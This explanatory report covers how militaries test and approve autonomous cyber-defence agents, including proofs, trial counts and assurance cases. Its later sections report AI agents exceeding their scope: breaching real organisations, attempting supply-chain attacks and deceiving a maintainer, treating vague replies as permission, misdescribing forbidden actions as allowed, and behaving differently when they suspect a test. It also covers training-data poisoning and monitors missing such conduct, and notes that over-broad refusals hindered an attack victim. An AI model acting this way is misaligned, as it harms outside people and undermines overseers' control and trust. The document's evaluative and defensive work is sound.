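"Proxies" are measurable signs that stand in for a legal category. A program might treat encrypted traffic at night as a sign of military use, although hospitals also encrypt their traffic. "Normative inversion" happens when software in effect reverses a legal presumption. For example, software that treats every unlisted machine as military reverses the presumption that protects schools and other normally civilian objects in cases of doubt. A programmer may have chosen that default because it was simpler. Reviewers can find it by asking what the software does when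 it has no information.

"Improvisation" is the hardest property to assess, because an agent may invent and use methods that didn't exist when it was reviewed. Reviewers can limit improvisation by approving a fixed list of actions.

### When does an update need a new review?

A system needs a new review when a change means the old evidence no longer reliably predicts how it will behave. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, includes a useful version of this rule, although it doesn't cover cyber capabilities. Senior officials must review an approved weapon again if changes to its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures are large enough to take it outside the earlier approval. Smaller changes still require tests to confirm that critical safety features work as before.

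Applied to the invented agent, the rule might work like this:

| Change | What the force should repeat |
|---|---|
| New malware signatures | Automated tests, including tests on essential programs |
| Repair to the agent's code | Tests of the monitor, the time limit and the stop command |
| Retraining, or a new language model | All the behavioural trials, and the legal review if expected effects change |
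| Use on another network | Checks of the map and permissions, and trials on that network |
| Permission to act on outside machines | The full review, because the agent may now be a weapon |

Even a routine change needs some testing, though a legal review of every antivirus signature would be pointless. In 2010, a faulty signature update from McAfee disrupted hospitals, and a test on an ordinary Windows computer might have caught the mistake.

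Software that keeps learning in operation is harder to assess because it may change every day. One solution is to freeze the version in use, let a copy learn separately, and release the copy only after it passes the tests. The agent would then respond more slowly to new attacks, but people would know which version they had approved.

Military departments are also trying to avoid repeating reviews. In September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered faster approvals for counter-drone weapons, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. The order doesn't cover cyber agents, but its rule on repeat reviews could work for them if "the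 same use" meant the same network and permissions, since an agent that is harmless on an office network may disconnect a hospital ward on another.

### What national rules require

Directive 3000.09 has the most detailed requirements for testing. Covered weapons must undergo realistic tests against opponents who adapt, and testers must look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. If a weapon can't finish an attack within the intended time and area, it must stop or ask its operator. Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before use. The deputy secretary can waive this review if there is an urgent military need.

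The 2023 directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", as the earlier versions did. It therefore doesn't require the senior approvals or the tests for a cyber weapon, though other American policies still require a legal review. The Lieber Institute's panel report describes the directive as part of US policy on AI but doesn't mention the exclusion.

The exclusion may be under review. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline, and the order did not specifically call for adding cyber capabilities. It would be sensible to add at least the agents that can damage systems outside American networks, because the directive's reasons for testing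 weapons in realistic conditions apply to them too.

The same memorandum called for standard methods of testing AI for national security and, if funds are available, a test range. It distinguishes reliability, which is performance under given conditions, from robustness, which includes performance outside the intended conditions. Testing the logistics agent with an accurate map would measure its reliability, and testing it with a map that has a few wrong entries would measure its robustness.

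Britain is a party to the protocol, so Article 36 binds it directly. Its defence ministry also issued *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936) in 2024. This directive applies to AI across the armed forces and the ministry, so it covers even a defensive agent that would not be classed as a weapon, such as one that isolates hospital machines. It requires ethical risk assessments and makes designated senior officers responsible for AI in their organisations. Its requirements are more general than the American ones, so much depends on the tests each project chooses.

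NATO leaves weapons reviews to its members. In 2021 it adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI: lawfulness, accountability, traceability, reliability, governability and bias mitigation. These give allies a common vocabulary, but each ally decides what evidence is enough. An ally that borrows another's agent should still review it, because the two may interpret the law differently and will have different networks.

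### Making suppliers answerable

Private companies build most of the AI that armed forces use, and they generally don't focus on the law of war. The Lieber Institute's panel concluded that a state cannot transfer its legal duties to a supplier. But the state can write requirements into the contract, and the panel suggested adding compliance with the law of war to the standards that American defence contractors must already meet.

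A clause that only says "the product shall comply with IHL" would be hard to enforce. The supplier doesn't choose the targets, and a court would have to decide whether the software or the commander caused a breach. It works better to turn each legal need into something that both sides can check:

- **Limits:** the agent must stop within five seconds of a command in every acceptance test, or the government need not pay.
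- **Information:** the supplier must give legal reviewers the test results, known faults and details of the model.
- **Changes:** the supplier may not alter the model or its safeguards without approval.
- **Incidents:** the supplier must report new faults promptly, preserve records and help investigators.

The Army's requirements for Project Griffin, including an "undo" function and a "kill switch", could become acceptance tests. The contract should also specify who pays for new trials after an update, because otherwise both sides have a reason to call the update minor.

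The White House memorandum goes further on changes, requiring agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This helps a weapons review, because the force might otherwise approve one model and receive another a month later. But agencies must also ensure that no company can disable such a system or prevent its use. A supplier that found a dangerous fault, or learned that a force was using its agent unlawfully, would have no technical way to shut the agent down. The force therefore needs its own stop function and someone outside the project with the authority to use it.

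### Proof, simulation and trials

A proof covers every case within a mathematical model. In 2026, for example, Hsain and Almuhammadi showed by elimination that a shielded defender could always keep the safety rules on their simulated five-machine network. No number of tests could give the same certainty, because tests cover only some of the possible runs, but the result holds only for the model.

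Proofs about real code can be just as strict. In *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018), Gerwin Klein and colleagues describe an unmanned helicopter that used seL4, a small operating-system core whose code researchers had mathematically verified. Professional attackers started with full control of one part of the onboard computer but could not break into the rest. The proof and the failed attack together are stronger evidence than the proof alone, because the attackers could also have exploited mistakes in the proof's assumptions. A similar proof could show that the invented agent cannot bypass its monitor, but not that the hospital's register is complete.

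In a simulated network, testers can run thousands of attacks on an agent cheaply and without danger. In *Less is More? Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (2025), Elizabeth Bates, Chris Hicks and Vasilios Mavroudis trained defensive agents on simulated networks of 2 to 50 machines. Some agents received detailed rewards and penalties for many events, while others received simpler rewards, for example for keeping the network free of intruders. They scored all the agents with a separate measure of how well each had protected the network, and the simpler rewards produced more effective defenders. This is a good reason not to accept an agent's training score as evidence. A force should choose its own measure, such as the number of minutes patient records are unavailable, and keep it out of the training.

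Trials on running machines include problems that a simulation's designers may leave out, such as software that fails to restart. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), by Francesco Balassone and colleagues, tested language-model agents in 23 contests in which they attacked and defended real services. The defending agents patched a weakness in 54 per cent of cases. The figure fell to 24 per cent when the service also had to stay available, and to 15 per cent when the agents also had to prevent every intrusion. A hospital that looked only at the first figure would count some patches as successes even though they took its own service offline.

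The contest machines were still much simpler than a 10,000-machine military network. A force can test the agent under more realistic conditions by letting it observe the force's real network and propose actions without carrying them out. Analysts then compare the proposals with what they would have done. This "shadow" trial uses real alarms and endangers nobody, but it cannot show what effects the agent's actions would have had.

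### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose the invented agent takes one action for each of its 109 daily alarms, and testers run 300 independent trials without a breach. The agent's true breach rate, *p*, could still be above zero. The chance that *n* trials all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers usually look for the rate at which such a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance:

**(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 1 per cent**

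This is called a 95 per cent upper bound. The agent may be much better than that, but the trials can't rule out a rate of 1 per cent. At 109 actions a day, that would be about one breach a day.

For small rates, *p* is roughly 3 divided by *n*, so supporting a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many trials. A limit of one breach a year means one in 109 × 365 = 39,785 actions, and supporting it takes about three times that many trials, or roughly 120,000.

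| Expected rate the force wants to support | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| About one breach a day | 300 |
| At most one a week | 2,300 |
| At most one a month | 9,800 |
| At most one a year | 119,000 |

Running 119,000 simulated trials takes about 33 hours at one second each. A shadow trial would take three years to cover as many cases at 109 alarms a day. A test network that takes half an hour to run and reset each case would need nearly seven years, and ten networks would need about eight months. Faster computers help only as far as the simulation is accurate. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini explained in 1993 why testing alone can't establish extremely low failure rates for software.

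A single breach raises the number of trials required for the same limit to about 189,000. If developers then repair the fault, the earlier trials no longer count in full, because the repaired agent is a different program.

The calculation also requires the trials to be independent and similar to real use. If the 300 trials replay 30 incidents ten times each, a fixed rule would respond the same way each time, so the testers would have only 30 independent results. The upper bound would then rise to 9.5 per cent, or about ten breaches a day.

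Testing only the most dangerous cases can save effort. Only five of the 109 daily alarms concern machines that the hospital uses. If the medical rule could be breached only in responding to those five, about 5,500 trials without a breach would support a limit of one breach a year. This shortcut is risky because testers who relied on the out-of-date map would have left out the name server.

Directive 3000.09 defines minimising failures as reducing them to "acceptable levels", and leaves an official to set the thresholds for risk and reliability. This is better than demanding perfection, which no trial can demonstrate. Needlessly isolating one laptop a day may be acceptable, but interrupting an operation even once a year may not be. The force should set the limit before testing starts, so that it can't choose one to fit the results.

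### Joining the evidence to a claim

An assurance case is a written argument that connects evidence to a claim about a system. Its writers break the main claim into smaller ones, give the evidence for each, and list their assumptions. For the logistics network, the main claim might be that the agent will cut a ward off from its records at most once a year. It could depend on these claims:

1. The monitor blocks the isolation of any machine that the records show to be medical. (Evidence: a proof.)
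2. Every isolation command passes through the monitor. (Evidence: attempts by independent testers to bypass it.)
3. The records include every machine that the wards need. (Evidence: checks at the hospital.)
4. The agent in use is the version that the force tested. (Evidence: its hash.)

This structure is more useful than a folder of test reports because it shows where evidence is missing. If reviewers are 95 per cent sure of each of the four claims, and their doubts are independent, they should be only about 81 per cent sure that all of them are true.

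The third claim is the weakest. If technicians check 300 randomly chosen machines and find no missing dependency, the same calculation as before allows for errors on up to about 1 per cent of the network, or 100 machines. The old name server could easily be one of them.

An assurance case can mislead most when several kinds of evidence seem to confirm each other but share an assumption. Suppose the engineers use the same map to write the proof, build the simulation and set up the test network, and the map wrongly labels the name server as an office machine. All three succeed, and the reviewers may think they have three independent reasons for confidence, but the evidence confirms only that the agent is safe if the map is right.

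People who write these cases may also start from the conclusion they want. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case, a type of assurance case, was full of errors. Its writers had generally assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had left about 40 per cent of the hazards unresolved. The Nimrod had a large file of safety documents, but a careful search for hazards might have prevented the fire.

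Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby therefore recommend in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) that writers look for "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false. A force can give this job to people outside the project and let them delay approval until somebody answers their objections. On the invented network, they might ask the hospital to disconnect the name server briefly during planned maintenance, with paper drug charts ready on every ward. The ward terminals would fail within minutes, and the force would learn more from this than from another thousand simulated runs based on the same map.

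## Why might a constraint that passed its tests fail in operation?

A constraint can pass its tests and fail later because each test covers one version of the software on one network with particular data. In operation, the network may be different, the data may be false, or the human supervisor may be unreachable. An adversary can also search for cases nobody tested. In 2026, several commercial AI agents acted outside their authorised scope, in simulations and against real organisations.

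### The test network differs from the real one

A simulation contains only what its designers knew about and chose to include. Suppose a monitor on the invented logistics network reconnects every isolated machine after 15 minutes. In the simulation, programs resume as soon as the connection returns. On the real network, the hospital pharmacy's program freezes when it loses its server, and a technician has to restart it. If the agent isolates the server at three in the morning, the program stays frozen until the technician arrives at eight, even though the monitor reconnects the server after 15 minutes.

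Even good simulations leave out a lot. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built Zero Energy, a simulated company network, to measure how well models can attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over the network's research systems in every completed run. The network had no cloud services, real users or old systems, and no security team to respond. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which describes another set of simulated networks, does not cover phishing or attacks through suppliers' software. Both projects measure attacking skill rather than compliance with limits, but such gaps would also weaken a test of compliance. For example, a test on a network without users cannot show whether an agent would cut people off from a service they need.

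Real networks can be easier or harder to attack than simulated ones. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the Zero Energy results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

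A router misconfiguration in Zero Energy gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, even though a security company had helped build the network and the NCSC had helped review it. If experts can miss such a mistake in a small network they built themselves, a military force should expect mistakes in its map of 10,000 machines.

### The network or the software changes

Suppose the hospital orders blood through a server on its register of medical machines. The server breaks down, and staff move the service to a spare office computer that is not on the register. The monitor still protects the broken server but lets the agent isolate the office computer. The original tests would still pass if repeated, because they check only whether the monitor protects listed machines.

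Such errors build up between checks. If staff make four unrecorded changes a day and technicians check the whole map every 30 days, each error lasts an average of 15 days, so the map contains about 60 errors on average. With daily checks it would contain about two. More trials of the agent would not change either number.

Updating the agent can also make a constraint fail, even if the constraint itself hasn't changed. Suppose the old version always isolated machines through the network switches, so a monitor on the switches caught every forbidden isolation in the tests. If the new version sometimes isolates machines by changing a firewall rule instead, the monitor never receives those commands. The tests showed only that the monitor was sufficient for the way the old version isolated machines.

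### An adversary supplies false data

The agent can apply its rules only to what its sensors report. On the invented network, an intruder who makes an infected laptop look like a ward terminal gains ten minutes, because the agent follows its rule and waits for the analyst. Tests in which every machine is what it appears to be would not reveal this weakness.

An adversary may also poison a model by corrupting its training data. AISI, working with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, reported in October 2025 that poisoning may be easier than people had believed. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of very different sizes. The trigger only made the models write nonsense, so the experiment does not show that an adversary could plant a behaviour as specific as "ignore this intruder".

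A model with a hidden trigger behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input, so it will probably pass ordinary tests. If the trigger is one of a million possible machine names and testers try 10,000 of them, they have a 1 per cent chance of finding it.

### Why test statistics fail against an adversary

Statistical limits based on clean trials assume that the mix of cases in operation will be much the same as in the tests. Suppose the agent breaks a rule in one of 10,000 equally common situations. At 109 actions a day, that situation would come up by chance about once every three months, but an adversary who knows which one it is can create it repeatedly.

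Random trials estimate the average probability that the agent breaks the rule across the situations the testers chose, but an adversary looks for the situation where that probability is highest. The average can be very low even if the agent is certain to break the rule in some situation, so random trials alone cannot put a useful limit on the adversary's success rate. Only a proof or a test of every situation could rule out such a weakness, and either would depend on having the right list of situations.

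The adversary first has to find a situation in which the constraint fails, but can search for it unobserved using a stolen copy of the agent. An attacker who tried 20,000 situations at random would have about an 86 per cent chance of finding it. A skilled attacker would probably need fewer tries by learning from near misses.

Failures also stop being independent once the adversary succeeds. If three networks run the same agent, whatever defeats it on one will probably defeat it on the others. The chance of all three failing together is then much higher than the one in a trillion it would be if each had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of a breach. Forces should therefore also pay skilled people to try to make the agent break its rules. If they fail, this shows only that they could not do it in the time they had.

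### The supervisor does not answer

A rule such as "call the analyst" may have passed its tests because an analyst answered every time. Kott warns that cutting or falsifying the link to a remote centre may be one of the first things sophisticated malware does. The agent gets no answer if the link is cut, and it may receive a false approval if malware imitates the centre.

Digital signatures let the agent reject a forged approval, but they don't help when a genuine one is missing or arrives too late. If the analyst approves isolating a ward's server while the ward is using paper charts, and the message arrives 20 minutes later, the nurses may have gone back to their screens. Each approval should therefore carry an expiry time, and the tests should include late, missing and forged replies.

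### Several agents each keep their rules

A constraint can pass every test of each agent by itself and still fail when two agents act at the same time. Suppose the force's agent controls one of the two gateways to the wards' records and the hospital's agent controls the other. Each agent may switch off its own gateway only if the other gateway is working. An intruder infects both gateways. Both agents check that the other gateway is working before either switches off its own, and a few seconds later both gateways are off. Neither agent has broken its rule, but the wards can no longer access their records.

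Agents can also do too much together while each stays within its own limit. If each of 20 agents may isolate 3 per cent of a network, together they can isolate 60 per cent of it. A separate component can enforce a common limit on the total, and a shared lock that only one agent can hold at a time can protect the gateways. Both remedies create a new weak point, because an agent that cannot reach the lock or the component cannot act.

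People and agents can also interfere with each other. An agent might isolate a server while a remote centre is restoring it from a backup. Kott therefore calls for a clear procedure for transferring responsibility between the agent and the centre, and for coordinating them when both have to act. The handover needs its own tests, especially for when contact returns halfway through a response.

### Agents outside their authorised scope in 2026

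In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it tested on cyber tasks sometimes tried to cheat. AISI counted it as cheating if a model pursued its goal by doing something that the rules forbade or that lay outside the task's scope (Axios, *AI's alarming new skill*, 2026). According to The Decoder, the five models' rates ranged from 7.8 per cent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. AISI also notes that, when asked afterwards, the models often described such actions as allowed.

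Some agents also reached real organisations during tests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) summarises the main cases. In July, agents that had broken out of an internal OpenAI evaluation breached Hugging Face. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to three organisations' systems. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files.

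Anthropic later assessed four incidents, all in evaluations that the same partner had built. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, and the testers relied on that isolation, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet. In one case an agent published a malicious software package. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) points out that the effects of such an action can spread beyond its immediate target, for example to anyone who installs the package.

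AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cyber challenge with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

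The report gives several reasons why agents went out of scope. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made it look impossible within the permitted scope. Nobody had told the agents not to use their internet access against others. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider it quickly enough as models improved. But some agents went out of scope even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended, so correcting the instructions would not have kept every agent in scope.

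Some agents also found and used accounts and files that another agent had left online. The runs were therefore not fully independent, so the 10 bad runs should not be counted as 10 separate failures.

### AISI's simulated tests

AISI then built a test that could not harm outsiders. For *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues placed OpenAI models in up to 100 simulated scenarios. Each involved a difficult cyber challenge that earlier attempts had failed to solve, and internet access appeared to be available incidentally. The researchers tested whether the model would attempt a supply-chain attack, which means putting malicious code into software that others use.

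GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver such code in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios, never did. The figures count attempts to deliver the code, whether or not the simulated maintainer accepted it, although Help Net Security calls them completed attacks.

The rate would probably have been lower if Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking, had been on. The limit on each run's length lowered the rate, because some runs ended before the model reached the behaviour being measured. Souly and colleagues think Astra may have behaved as it did in some cases because it recognised signs of a simulation, but they still find the results concerning.

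Clearer instructions greatly reduced unsanctioned actions but did not eliminate them. In the ten scenarios where Astra had gone out of scope most often in early tests, it took unsanctioned actions in 26 of 50 runs. When the instructions included a sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in four of 49 runs, or about 8 per cent.

In the same ten scenarios, before the clarification, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82 per cent of runs. The automated reply was always to use its best judgement, and in 44 per cent of runs Astra treated this as permission. Testing only whether the agent asks for approval would have missed this problem. Approval should require a valid answer that names the action, and anything else should count as a refusal.

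The rise from GPT-5.5 to Astra also shows why updates need new tests. OpenAI had reported from its own tests that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Both findings can be true if Astra behaves better in ordinary work but worse when a hard task seems to have no permitted solution. A force that switched models because of OpenAI's results would have had little evidence about how Astra behaves on such tasks.

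A later investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), found that what a model says about an action may not predict whether it will act that way. The researchers recreated the July incident in a simulation and edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 still attacked in every run they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

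Six of the seven models in that comparison frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, they said an attack would harm real people. The exception was Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that it did better partly because it more often recognised that it might be in a test. If so, its good result is weaker evidence of how it would behave in operation.

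### Do these results apply to military agents?

The percentages do not apply to military agents. AISI chose hard tasks that gave models a reason to go out of scope. A military agent may run on a sealed network, have narrower permissions or use a model with different training.

The test conditions are closer to military use than to ordinary commercial use in how they treat cyber classifiers. A company that sells a chatbot can leave its classifiers on, but a force that wants an agent to attack networks would have to remove or loosen them because they block that work. The tasks are also similar, since agents like those the US Army wants under ECHOTRIBBLE would have a goal inside somebody else's network and some freedom to choose how to reach it.

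The results show that an instruction about scope can greatly reduce violations without preventing them. They also show the danger of letting an agent reach systems it isn't authorised to attack. OpenAI explains that AISI meant to authorise attacks only on the simulated networks, but the agents could also reach the live internet. A military order that names only a port's scheduling server has the same weakness if the agent can also reach the ferry companies' systems.

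### Checks that continue after release

Monitoring during operation can catch failures that the tests missed, if it works quickly enough. In AISI's incident, the unsanctioned actions started on 25 July, but general security monitoring did not detect the unusual data transfers until 28 July. AISI then stopped the runs within about an hour. It is now adding monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen, and Anthropic has introduced similar controls.

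A monitor can only stop a breach it detects. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in Anthropic's own incident, because the model's invalid reasoning would have made its actions seem justified. OpenAI also says that methods beyond examining a model's written reasoning are needed. Monitoring commands and connections avoids relying on that reasoning, but it may still miss the effects on a hospital ward. A month without alerts is therefore weaker evidence of compliance than a month without breaches. If the monitor detects only half of all breaches, the force needs twice as many actions without an alert to support the same upper limit on the breach rate.

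Permissions that expire automatically limit how long an outdated judgement can cause harm. If the agent's permission to isolate office computers ends every morning, whoever renews it has a chance to notice that one of those computers now handles blood orders. But expiry doesn't ensure that anyone checks, because a commander can renew 40 permissions with one click, including any that are out of date. Expiry can also leave the network undefended if the commander is unreachable during an attack.

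Extending autonomy in stages lets a force learn from real use while mistakes still do little harm. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before using it more widely inside the company, but the most concerning behaviour appeared only in later, monitored use. The institute therefore argues for staged deployment and repeated authorisation.

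A good record at one stage is weak evidence of how the agent will use powers it does not yet have. If it has only proposed isolations, nobody knows how it would respond when an isolation it carried out itself goes wrong. An adversary who has found a weakness may also wait to exploit it until the agent has enough power to make an attack worthwhile.

Re-testing after a change is good at catching old faults that return. OpenAI did this with Astra by repeating attacks that had got past earlier safeguards. AISI turned real incidents into a new test for other models. But Help Net Security reports that AISI considers it an urgent and unsolved problem to find failures that no earlier model has shown.

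Re-testing also depends on somebody knowing that something has changed. A supplier may announce an update, but an adversary will not reveal that it has found a weakness, and hospital staff may not mention that they have moved a service. The force should therefore also run some tests at random times. For example, technicians could connect a decoy that behaves like a ward terminal but is not on the register, raise a false alarm about it, and see whether the agent tries to isolate it. This would test the register and the agent together, but only for the kinds of mistake the technicians thought to imitate.

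### When stopping is not the safe choice

Designers often make a system stop when it loses contact or detects something unexpected. Stopping is usually right for an attack, because the people running it can try again later, but a defensive agent that stops may leave an intruder free to continue.

| What the agent is doing when it loses contact | If it stops | If it carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking the port's server | The attack may fail | Civilians may suffer harm that nobody can halt |
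| Moving a ward to a new server, with the old one already off | The ward has no server | The ward gets its server back, unless the plan was wrong |
| Containing malware that is spreading towards the hospital | The malware may reach the wards | It may cut off a ward by mistake |

Refusing to help can also do harm. After the July breach, Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse the attack but ran into the safeguards of American models, according to Axios. The safeguards were presumably meant to prevent misuse, but they hindered the victim, which used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, instead.

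Losing contact is also evidence that an attack may be under way. Suppose the link fails for ordinary reasons in one hour out of 1,000, an attack is in progress in one hour out of 10,000, and attackers cut the link in half of those hours. Over 100,000 hours, the link would fail about 100 times for ordinary reasons and five times because of attackers. A link failure would therefore raise the probability of an attack from 0.01 per cent to about 5 per cent, but about 19 failures in 20 would still be harmless.

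An adversary who knows how the agent responds to losing contact can exploit that response. If the agent stops, the adversary can switch off the defence by cutting the link. If the agent gains extra powers, the adversary can cut the link and then trick it into disconnecting a hospital. The best compromise is probably to limit the agent, while it is out of contact, to a short list of brief, reversible actions that a commander has approved in advance. It should also be able to finish a step that would be dangerous to leave half done, such as moving a ward's systems to a new server.

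A force can test this arrangement by cutting the link during an exercise, but it cannot be sure the list will suit an attack nobody has seen before. The force can also make a wrong choice less dangerous by changing the network. Haigh advises organisations to ensure they can isolate compromised systems while keeping critical services running. On the invented network, that could mean giving every ward a second way to reach its drug charts. This would help patients whether the agent stopped too soon or carried on too long.
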